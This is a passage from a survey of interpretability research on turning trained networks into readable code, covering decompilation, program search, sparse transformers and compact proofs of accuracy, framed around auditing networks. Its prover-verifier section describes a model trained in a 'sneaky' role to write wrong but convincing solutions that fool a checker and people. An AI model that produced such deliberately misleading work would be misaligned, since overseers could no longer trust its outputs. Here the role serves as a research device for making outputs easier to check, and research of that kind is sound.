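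MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, where solving meant producing a program that was always right. The sample was favourable, because Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly. Some related tasks came out differently:

| Task | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers digit by digit | base 2 | bases 3 to 7 |
| Keep a running total modulo n | n = 3 | n = 4 to 8 |
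| Tell whether the last k bits contain an odd number of 1s | k = 2 and 3 | k = 4 |
| Add up the last k numbers | k = 2 to 7 | none |
| Track the smallest, largest or most common number so far | none | all five versions |

Michaud and colleagues found two main causes of failure. Sometimes the internal states lay close to a grid, but noise put a few wrong numbers in the table. A person can often guess the rule behind a table with a few errors, but the formula search needs a perfect one. In other cases the network didn't use separate states. The networks that found the most common number represented information as a continuous quantity, so there was no grid to recover. Many failures were narrow, and Michaud and colleagues expected better training to fix some of them.

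They also gave the tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest language model, which solved 30 of them from examples, including 11 that MIPS had missed. That comparison matters to someone who just wants a working program, but an auditor wants to know what a particular network does, which a program written from examples of the task can't show. MIPS is also limited as an auditing tool because it trains its own network and picks the smallest that works, while auditors usually have to take the network they are given. The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), calls MIPS a proof of concept and describes the longer-term aim as turning AI models into programs that people can formally verify.

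### Small transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) starts from a transformer trained in the ordinary way, whereas *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a special kind of transformer. RASP is a small programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. `select` picks out earlier positions and `aggregate` averages the values there, as an attention head does. Other operations transform each position separately, as the neurons do.

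The method first rewrites the whole network as a RASP program that behaves identically. This requires one approximation. A transformer rescales its numbers between layers by an amount that depends on the input, and the method replaces this with a fixed rescaling. If this changes the network's behaviour too much, the method fails.

The exact program is usually far too long to read. It has a separate variable for each route information can take through the network, and each attention head needs a line for every pair of variables from earlier layers. This gives 56 lines for a network with one layer of four heads, and 16,201,616 lines for a network with four such layers.

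The second stage removes unnecessary parts of the network. A training procedure attaches an adjustable gate to each connection and closes as many gates as it can while keeping the outputs close to the original ones. The procedure works in steps, so it never writes out all 16 million lines. Finally, the method tries to replace the remaining tables of learned numbers with standard operations from a library, such as "look at the previous position".

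Both networks just described had learned to find the most frequent symbol in a string, and both shrank to three lines of code. The program calculates each symbol's share of the string, uses the shares as scores, and outputs the highest-scoring symbol.

Another program copies a list in which no number occurs twice. At each position, it first records the number that came just before. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the program has just written 23, it looks for the position where it recorded 23, finds 6 in the list there, and writes 6. These steps don't depend on the length of the list, so a reader can see why the network works on lists longer than any in its training. A reader can also predict trouble if 23 occurs twice, because two positions would then match.

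Every operation in the copying program comes from the library, but other short programs still contain learned parts. One line of the sorting program applies a function that no library operation could replace. Huang and colleagues inferred from its output on twelve sample inputs that it picks the strongest candidate for the next number, or ends the list if there isn't one. Their reading is plausible, but that line is still a small neural network, so the number of lines understates how much a reader has to take on trust.

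The method worked best on networks that could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The formal languages in this table are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as correctly nested brackets:

| | Tasks with a network that generalized | Decompiled | Tasks with none | Decompiled |
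|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This fits an earlier conjecture that transformers generalize to longer inputs when a short RASP program exists for the task. On that view, networks that fail on long inputs have learned a collection of special cases that no short program describes.

The pattern is partly due to the test, which required a program to match its network on inputs of up to 150 symbols, including lengths at which a network that doesn't generalize gives erratic answers. Huang and colleagues therefore took six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but poor at lengths 101 to 150, and required a match only up to length 50. They could then decompile three of the six. They still couldn't decompile the other three, so some networks that are almost perfect within their training range seem to work in a complicated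 way. On the five formal languages where the method failed despite good generalization, the fixed rescaling broke the network, which doesn't rule out a short algorithm in some other form.

Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks from different random starting points for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. All ten networks trained to find the most frequent symbol yielded the same program. For a task that mixes three such problems, two networks yielded programs even though none of the ten generalized well, so the link between generalizing well and yielding a program isn't strict.

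In this study, a program succeeds if it gives the same output as the network at every position on at least 90 percent of random inputs. A successful program can therefore differ from its network on up to one input in ten. Passing this test is good evidence that the program captures the main algorithm, but the standard is loose for an auditor looking for rare misbehaviour.

### Attention heads in language models

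In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried to explain only one kind of part in real language models, the attention head. For each word in a text, an attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the words it can attend to, which produces a table of weights. They aimed to find a Python function that predicts this table from the text alone.

They ran four models on simple short stories and recorded the tables of all 1,664 attention heads. The largest was a Llama model with about three billion weights. For each head, they gave a language model the strongest entries and asked it to write the function, which could use standard software for analysing grammar. They then showed the language model where its function had done best and worst, and asked for one revision. Writing all the programs cost about $150.

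Their first measure is the overlap between the real table and the predicted one. They compare the two weights for each entry, then divide the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a head gives three words the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program predicts 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The smaller weights add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the overlap is 54 percent, although the program misplaced only 30 percent of the weight.

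The average overlap, using the best program for each head, was 69 percent for GPT-2, 74 percent for TinyLlama and 79 percent for the larger Llama model. An overlap of 69 percent means that about 18 percent of the weight is in the wrong place. The averages in an appendix are lower for two of the models, at 61 percent for GPT-2 and 67 percent for TinyLlama. BERT, which can use later words as well as earlier ones, was harder to match.

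The program that best matched a head had usually been written for a different head. This was true of 96 percent of heads in GPT-2 and nearly all heads in TinyLlama. Programs overlapped with the heads they were written for by an average of only 46 percent in GPT-2 and 28 percent in TinyLlama. The language model was therefore better at writing varied candidates than at working out what a given head does, and much of the success comes from searching through them.

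The second measure tests whether the programs can replace the heads. Hayes and colleagues replaced the tables of some heads with the programs' predictions, ran the model on more stories, and measured its perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model predicts the next word about as well as someone guessing among ten equally likely words. They could replace as many as a quarter of the heads with a 16 percent increase in perplexity, which would be from 10 to 11.6 in this example. This adds about 0.21 bits per word to the text's description length.

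A control suggests that the programs contain real information. When Hayes and colleagues replaced 5 percent of TinyLlama's heads with a simple pattern based only on position, its perplexity rose by more than 1,000 percent. Overlap is also a good guide to the damage caused by replacing a head, which was much smaller for heads with a higher overlap.

Replacing a quarter of the heads makes less than a quarter of the model readable, because the programs predict only which words a head attends to. The learned weights still determine what the head does with those words, and the programs don't replace the model's neurons. The replaced heads were also the easiest ones, since Hayes and colleagues started with the highest overlap. Many of the best-matched heads in GPT-2 attend mainly to the first word of the text, and a program for that is short but not very informative.

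Some of the replaced heads may not have mattered much. Earlier research found that one can remove many attention heads, and Hayes and colleagues suspect a similar effect in some of their own results, where a few replacements slightly improved a model's answers. They report that models maintained their performance on six multiple-choice tests with up to 30 to 40 percent of heads replaced. Each test had only 200 questions, too few to reliably detect a drop of a few percentage points.

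### Networks that language models wrote

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a small network without training it. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the MIT experiments and asked whether the weights could be turned back into code.

The network in their main example plays a small version of Breakout, a game in which a paddle keeps a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks. They gave the network's weights, the rules and the game's source code to two agents, one running Astra and the other Claude Opus 5.5. The agents could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Each produced a Python program within about six minutes. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game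 states tested, and over 1,000 games they had exactly the same average score.

The agents also agreed on how the network works. Two units track the ball's direction, and four others compute which column it will come down in, allowing for bounces. The next layer steers the paddle there. This matches the design Astra described when it wrote the weights. Neither agent found any connection to the bricks, so the network doesn't aim at them. An audit should turn up facts like this, which a good score would not reveal.

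The method also reproduced mistakes. The same two models decompiled three other written networks, including one that averaged only 1 point, and the resulting programs again matched the networks on every move tested.

Goworek and colleagues contrast these networks with trained ones, whose weights look very different. Astra's network has 20,486 weights, of which only 815 are nonzero, and it uses 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Its decision units have weights of 200 to 1,000, so each is always fully on or fully off, like the condition in an `if` statement. A network trained to play the game by trial and error uses nearly all its weights. Their median size is 0.08, and the largest is below 9. Training spreads a computation over many units that each respond by degrees, and nobody chooses a unit's purpose in advance. A written network starts as a plan, so an agent that decompiles it recovers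 a program that already existed.

Language models did much worse on trained networks, although the tests were harder because the models had no tools. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of networks they had trained on three new games. Astra reliably identified where things were on the board, which a simple picture of the first layer also shows, but it mostly failed to identify the rules. In one game, the player stands on a mole and hits it by choosing to do nothing, but Astra described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them.

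In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) ran a similar test with Claude Opus 5.5 and image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude got some local calculations right, such as inferring that one network had stopped after about three training steps. But it mistook a network that sorts satellite images with 99.57 percent accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs, apparently because the network resembled those for a well-known dataset. Ahmed found no sign that Claude followed the computation from input to output.

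### Size, task and exactness

A large network can have a short program, as the reduction from 16 million lines to three shows. Whether a network has one seems to depend more on the kind of task than on the number of weights, and experiments with networks that were written rather than trained suggest why. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognizes handwritten digits, its attempts were right about 50 percent of the time. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82 percent, and a trained network of the same size gives 97 percent. Astra could describe loops and strokes, but nobody knows a short list of rules that recognizes handwriting well.

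In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) found the same divide on a wider range of tasks. They had agents write transformers without training them and keep the networks as understandable as possible. On 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, the agents using Claude Opus 5.5 reached 100 percent accuracy, and their smallest perfect networks had a median of 166 weights. On four language tasks, the networks had about 190,000 weights and were less accurate. The one that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative relies on 1,515 handwritten word patterns.

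Mehta and colleagues then had an agent describe each network in at most 200 words and asked a fresh session to rebuild it from the description. The rebuilt algorithmic networks were again fully accurate. The rebuilt language networks lost only 1.4 percentage points of accuracy on average, but their answers had a correlation of 0.74 with the originals', so they often differed on individual sentences.

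The extraction methods accept less exact results as the data gets closer to ordinary language. MIPS requires perfect accuracy on tasks with bits and whole numbers, Huang and colleagues accept a 90 percent match on strings of symbols, and Hayes and colleagues accept a modest loss in predicting ordinary text. None of these methods has produced exact code for a whole network trained on natural images or language.

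The exact successes also involve algorithms that people already knew. Michaud and colleagues hope that MIPS will one day discover new ones, but they wrote their list of tasks themselves. The binary adder is a textbook method, and the copying program is the one theorists had predicted. These cases are good tests because the right answer is known, but they don't show whether the same methods would produce something readable from a network whose algorithm nobody has thought of.

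## Making the search produce readable solutions

Shortening, copying and decompiling all start from a finished solution, produced by a search that didn't select for readability. Researchers can also change the search itself, by limiting it to forms that people can read or by rewarding solutions that are easy to check. Either approach helps an auditor only if the search still finds good solutions.

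### Searching for code

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), searches for short programs instead of network weights. It starts with a program in which one function can change, and a second program that scores the results. A language model sees two earlier versions of the function and writes a new one. FunSearch runs it, records its score and repeats the process about a million times. Among versions with the same scores, it tends to pick the shorter ones as examples for the model.

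Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each digit being 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to 0 modulo 3 in every position. The size of the largest cap set grows roughly like Cⁿ, and mathematicians knew that the constant C was between 2.2180 and 2.756.

To raise the lower bound, the researchers looked for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. The fixed part of the program takes candidates in order of priority and adds each one that breaks no rule. FunSearch wrote only the function that sets the priorities, and its first success raised the bound to 2.2184.

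When the researchers then read the function, they noticed that it treated positions 0, 4 and 8 of each list together, and did the same with three other groups of three positions. They checked the resulting set and found that rotating the digits within any one group left the set unchanged. They then told FunSearch to look only for sets with this kind of symmetry, which made the search space much smaller. One of the researchers recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that FunSearch quickly found much larger sets. A few lines of code generate the best one, which contains 237,984 lists of 24 digits and raised the bound to 2.2202. More than four-fifths of the total improvement came after people had read the code.

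FunSearch's preference for short programs may have helped here. Symmetric sets are rare, but they take less code to describe than irregular ones.

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can change whole files of up to several hundred lines. One of its most useful results is nevertheless a seven-line function that helps assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, print it in full. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The function gives the machine the score

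−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the scheduler prefers the machine with the highest score. The sum m/c + c/m is smallest when c and m are equal. If a job would take 20 percent of both resources on one machine, that machine scores −2.4. If it would take 10 percent of the processor capacity and 40 percent of the memory on another, that one scores −4.75. The rule therefore avoids using up a machine's memory while its processors still have room, which would leave them idle.

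This function recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources, and it had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues preferred this approach over deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network, because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug and predict.

### Code that stays opaque

AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. It found the method indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such methods by gradient descent. Fifteen rounds of changes made that program about 150 lines longer. The new lines add random noise, occasionally replace values with noise, and tighten and loosen a limit in cycles. The method itself is a list of numbers that a computer can check by expanding the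 products. A programmer can follow each line of the search program, but neither the program nor the list explains why 48 multiplications are enough.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) call this use of AlphaEvolve search mode. They used it by default when they wanted good constructions and didn't need to understand them, and they report that its programs are hard to interpret. In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve has to write one program that solves a problem for every size n. This is harder, but a program that works for many sizes is more likely to contain a general idea. When the researchers wanted interpretable programs, they showed AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small n, because it generalized better with less data.

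One of these experiments concerned Nikodym sets in a finite space. For every point x in the space, such a set must contain some line through x, except possibly x itself. Mathematicians want these sets to be as small as possible. AlphaEvolve's first construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that another AI system had trouble analysing. The researchers still understood it well enough to replace those surfaces with simpler ones and some random choices, which gave a better construction than both AlphaEvolve's and the best previously known.

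Code search doesn't always produce new ideas. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) studied 121 runs of four similar systems. The systems most often adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30 percent of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. On mathematical tasks, the best program from a run typically had a third more lines and 70 percent more numerical constants than the starting program. An auditor may find no reason for many of those constants except that the program scored well with them.

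A user can try to limit this growth. Novikov and colleagues note that a separate language model can grade programs for simplicity, and that AlphaEvolve can include the grade in its score.

### Networks that turn into programs

Researchers can also restrict a network to operations people can read. Friedman, Wettig and Chen did this in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). Their method turns transformers into readable programs, whereas earlier tools compiled readable programs into transformers, as *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains.

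A Transformer Program keeps its information in separate named variables, whereas an ordinary transformer mixes it in long lists of numbers. Each attention head applies a matching rule to chosen variables, then either copies one value or adds up the values at the positions that match. The neurons act as lookup tables. Gradient descent can't adjust all-or-nothing choices directly, so training starts with mixtures of the options and gradually sharpens each mixture until one option remains. The finished network can be translated directly into Python.

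Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, tested how well this works on nine tasks. Their networks had one to four layers, with up to 16 attention heads and eight lookup tables in each. For each task they trained 240 networks, and these are some of the best results:

| Task | Output symbols correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sort a list | 100% | 100% |
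| Reverse a list | 99.96% | 99.8% |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Add two numbers, with hints | 91.5% | 39.7% |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Add two numbers | 75.1% | 2.7% |

Better training data and other changes raised whole-answer accuracy to 76 percent for addition and 84 percent for addition with hints. Part of the difficulty is the final sharpening, when the network has to stop mixing options and settle on one. One addition network got 90.5 percent of answers right while it could still mix options, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14 percent right.

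The readable code proved its worth on another task, which is to label each symbol in a list with the number of times it occurs. One program was right on every example in its test set. But when Lee and colleagues gave it seven copies of 4, it answered six. The relevant rule is easy to follow:

```
elif q_token in {"4"}:
    return k_token == "4"
```

For a 4, the program selects every position that contains a 4 and counts them, correctly getting seven. The error comes at the last step, when the program picks its answer from a list of labels that stops at six because no training example had seven as its answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new networks, which all answered correctly on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols.

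The Transformer Programs for ranking symbols by frequency were harder to understand. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, one of them should have returned 4, 3, 1 but returned 4, 4, 1. It had counted the 4s correctly, but its last step multiplies counts by a table of learned weights, and this count lowered the correct answer's score by 8.6 and the wrong answer's by only 1.4. Lee and colleagues could read each line of the program and trace this mistake, but they couldn't explain the weights or recover the ranking method as a whole.

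### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* restricts the design further with its Discrete Transformer, in which every variable is a single number. Each attention head can only copy a number from one position, and each arithmetic unit typically combines just two numbers. After training, a program tests whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value. Symbolic regression then finds a formula for each arithmetic unit.

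For a task that asks whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, this gave a Python function of fewer than 20 lines. Its main steps are

```
V3 = ((V1 + -0.41) * ((V0 - 0.41) * 3.57)) + -0.61
output = -0.56*V3 + 0.17*V0 + 0.10*V2 + 0.07*V1
```

where `V0` is the current bit, and `V1` and `V2` are both copies of the previous one. The constants look arbitrary, but multiplying out the brackets and rounding gives x + y − 2xy for bits x and y, which is exactly right. The extracted code was short but not yet clear, and ordinary algebra finished the job.

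The Discrete Transformer's programs were always right on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS, the method that extracts code from recurrent networks. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, that MIPS can't represent. But the comparison leaves out tasks whose rules the formula search couldn't express.

The design also lets researchers influence which algorithm the network learns. The network normally finds the larger of two numbers by computing y + ReLU(x − y). When the researchers removed the arithmetic units, it learned to copy the larger number instead. But the design also makes the network less powerful. Each part handles so little information that a task combining information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.

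### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried a looser restriction that still lets a network learn from ordinary text. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

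They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each one, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task with the rest switched off. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense networks that predicted text equally well.

The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and other single channels) and nine connections. One channel detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. At the end of the text, an attention head finds the mark using the first channel and copies its type from the second.

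Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues used this explanation to predict that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full network did fail on long lists, and so did dense networks of similar ability.

These are favourable examples, however. Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they analysed in detail because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. A circuit also covers only one task. The main parts of the quotation mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them.

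*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes beyond single tasks by examining weights one at a time. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models. However, these explanations don't yet show what the weights do together.

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run, as dense networks of similar ability. This is partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep networks interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights.

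### Rewarding solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Language models write out their solutions in words, so researchers can reward them for clarity without changing the network's design. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on school-level maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and made more mistakes.

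Kirchner and colleagues then added a smaller model as a checker and trained the two in alternating rounds:

1. The checker learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The solver writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it should be correct and convince the checker. In the sneaky role it should be wrong and still convince the checker.

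If the checker rates a solution above average, the solver gains points when the solution fits its role and loses points when it doesn't, in proportion to the rating. If the rating is below average, the solver gets a fixed penalty in either role. The sneaky role trains the checker against deception. Without it, the solver could learn to write solutions that sound convincing rather than solutions that are clear.

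In the same test with human judges, the helpful solutions became easier to judge over the rounds. By the end, people judged them about as accurately as they had judged the original model's solutions, and the model solved substantially more problems than it had at the start. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

Solutions that training made clearer to a small model were also clearer to people, which is encouraging because the training never involved people. In a pilot study with design flaws, the sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch. The method worked when the checker had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the solver's computing power. Training became unstable with a checker a tenth as large as the smallest of these, and the solutions were hard to follow when the checker was as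 large as the solver.

The method has two limits for auditing. It needs problems with known answers, at least during training. And although it makes the written solution easy to check, that solution may not describe how the network arrived at its answer.

### Whether restricted search can keep up

Each restriction on networks makes them less capable or requires more computing, so developers who want the most capable system have a reason to avoid it. The solutions that most need an audit will then come from unrestricted searches. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train leading models with sparse weights, or to use their method to explain existing ones completely.

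They propose instead to use sparse networks to study dense ones. They train a sparse network alongside an already trained dense network and add bridges, which are simple translators between the two networks' internal activity at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse network's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change across the bridge, which made the dense network much more likely to end the text with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test involving colons.

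A sparse network with bridges resembles a distilled student, but it has to match its teacher at every layer, not just in its answers. This standard is stricter, but the evidence from two tests on a four-layer network is preliminary. The tests show that the bridge can find where the dense network stores a fact, but not that the dense network processes the fact in the same steps as the sparse one. To save computing, Gao and colleagues suggest covering only a narrow and important range of behaviour, such as deception. An auditor would then have to assume that nothing important happens outside that range.

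Restrictions don't always reduce quality. Google's scheduling function outperformed the alternatives, and the search for cap sets improved when researchers narrowed it. But these problems had good solutions with a simple structure. Novikov and colleagues suspect that programs that build a solution directly work best when the solution is highly symmetric, and that other problems need specialized search programs, which people find hard to interpret.

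Developers could also leave the search unrestricted and ask for a readable solution afterwards. Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating a model's reasoning from its proof that the answer is correct, so that only the proof has to be legible. This suits mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. It was also possible to rewrite the 17.5-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis because Lean could check the new version. The approach suits a trained network less well, because people go on using the network itself, and a clear written argument for one of its answers doesn't show how it will behave on the next input.

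## Using proofs to measure how well a network has been explained

Researchers usually test an explanation of a network by running the network, either on sample inputs or after altering some of its parts. The dispute over permutation networks shows that two different explanations can both do well on such tests. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input.

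A compact proof establishes a lower bound on a network's accuracy in far fewer steps than checking every input would take. We can judge the explanation behind the proof by how short the proof is and how close its bound comes to the true accuracy. Proving that a network is at least 0 percent accurate takes no work but is uninformative. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy, but it takes a long time and requires no understanding. A good explanation makes it possible to write a short proof whose bound is close to the true accuracy.

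For each proof, a researcher writes a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number, then shows by ordinary mathematics that for any network with the same design, this number never exceeds that network's accuracy. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof, and the number of arithmetic operations in the run serves as the proof's length. A mistaken explanation can therefore make the guarantee weak but not false.

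### Picking the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no neurons. On average, they were right 99.92 percent of the time.

The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, so a 50 gets about 41 times as much as a 47. It then copies whatever it attends to. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only one input in 7,000.

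Brute force has to check 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, which takes about 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion, operations. Adding a fifth number to each input would make 64 times as many inputs to check.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. Suppose the input is 12, 7, 50, 31. The network gives its answer at the last position, so the 31 has a special role, and the 12 and the 7 are distractors. If the network would be right with two 12s as distractors, and also with two 7s, it must be right with one of each, because a mixture can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone. The program therefore needs to consider only the largest number, the last number and one distractor value, which gives at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations. It also assumes the least favourable order. This proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still guarantees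 95.3 percent accuracy.

Shorter proofs use more of the mechanism. Because attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, the program can treat all sufficiently small distractors together and assume the worst of them. Gross and colleagues wrote 100 variants of this proof, for a total of 102 strategies, and ran them on all 151 networks. These are some of the average results:

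| What the program checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Combinations of two | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Combinations of two, with cruder sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Combinations of two, with simplified attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The fourth row shows how much a proof's result depends on the way it adds up worst cases. Suppose one part of a network lowers a score by y and another raises it by y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The two effects always cancel. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately assumes that the first subtracts 10 and the second adds 0, so it allows for a loss of 10. A researcher who knows that both parts depend mainly on y can write a proof that combines them before taking the worst case, and it will allow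 for almost no loss.

The last column counts the values someone would still need in order to describe the network's behaviour, given the structure the proof assumes. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 scores for each of the 16,777,216 inputs, or about a billion values. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer values unexplained, which suggests they require more understanding.

Gross and colleagues also compared proofs of the same length. In the explanation, attention depends on size alone, and the bound tended to be tighter for networks that came closer to this. For the strategy with the clearest trend, how close the networks came accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the bound. The bound is therefore a rough measure of how well an explanation fits.

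The networks were among the easiest trained networks to explain, but cutting the proof from 2²⁵ to 2²¹ operations still lowered the guarantee by 25 percentage points. Gross and colleagues could do little to shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying. They also acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

### Structureless noise

Gross and colleagues met their main obstacle when they tried to simplify the calculation of attention. The network computes its attention scores by multiplying several matrices. In the product, the simple pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next-largest component, so the leftovers hardly matter. But multiplying the matrices takes many operations. A shorter proof would first reduce each matrix to its simple pattern, then put an upper limit on the combined error from the leftovers. Nobody knew why the leftovers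 would cancel, so the proof had to assume that they reinforced each other. This made the estimated error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless.

Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise. Suppose a network's score contains 10,000 small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are independent and random, the total error is typically about 1, but in the worst case it is 100. If the correct answer usually leads by 5, the network will almost always be right, but a proof that doesn't use the signs must allow for an error of 100, so it can't guarantee that the answer is correct.

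Depth makes this worse, because each layer works on the output of the one before. If each of 20 layers can double an error in the worst case, the proof has to allow for a millionfold increase, even if the errors never actually grow.

A researcher can avoid assuming the worst case by calculating the errors directly, which makes the proof long, or by finding a pattern that forces them to cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation, at least none that people could follow, of why errors don't build up. If so, a large network could have a good explanation in every respect that matters to an auditor and still have no short proof of its accuracy.

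### Testing explanations of permutation and addition networks

*Compact Proofs* left out neurons, which most networks have. Two later papers include neurons, but Jason Gross helped write both, so the evidence for the method still comes largely from one group of researchers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can grade an explanation however people arrived at it. This makes the method useful for comparing rival explanations.

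Wu and colleagues used it on the permutation networks. Their program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and is so symmetrical that running it once shows how it behaves on every input. The program then works out how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. If the correct answer leads by 5 in the idealized network and the differences could shrink that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right.

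On average this took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying all 14,400 inputs. The difference is small, but it would grow with the size of the group.

Slightly less than half of the networks got a strong guarantee, and most of the rest got 0 percent. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of those networks departed from the explanation, for instance by lacking some of the neurons it requires. They had not realized their explanation was incomplete until the proofs failed. The average guarantee was 91.7 percent for the 55 of 100 networks without such departures.

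The coset account gave no useful guarantee, but this doesn't refute it. Turning an informal explanation into a program takes judgement, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their program may have given a weaker guarantee than necessary. They consider a tight bound strong evidence for an explanation but a loose bound only weak evidence against it. Experiments that alter a network have the opposite weakness, because they can seem to support an explanation that is wrong. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's alterations on a network that could not be using cosets in the proposed way, the results were in the same direction as before.

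*Modular addition without black-boxes* applies the method to the Pizza algorithm's neurons, which approximate an integral much as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve. The curve is never steeper than a slope of 2, so each thin rectangle stays close to it. The program can therefore bound the total error in a single pass over the neurons, without trying any pair of inputs.

For the four frequencies of the main network, the proof shows that the error is at most 48 to 70 percent of the integral's typical size, depending on the frequency. The real error is 3 to 5 percent. The proof confirms that the explanation captures something about how the neurons work, but its bound is more than ten times the real error. This is partly because the rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and these errors partly cancel. No one knows how to calculate that effect without a lot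 of computation, so even this well-understood network has some of the noise problem.

The same study found that the Clock formula explains 98 percent of the variation in the network's final scores and the Pizza formula 86 percent, although the network was built in a way that favours the Pizza. The Clock formula fits better because the network also uses weaker waves at twice each main frequency. These waves help most when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of a circle, which is where the Pizza method is weakest. An auditor who relied on the Pizza formula alone would overestimate the network's weakness for those pairs.

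### Estimates instead of guarantees

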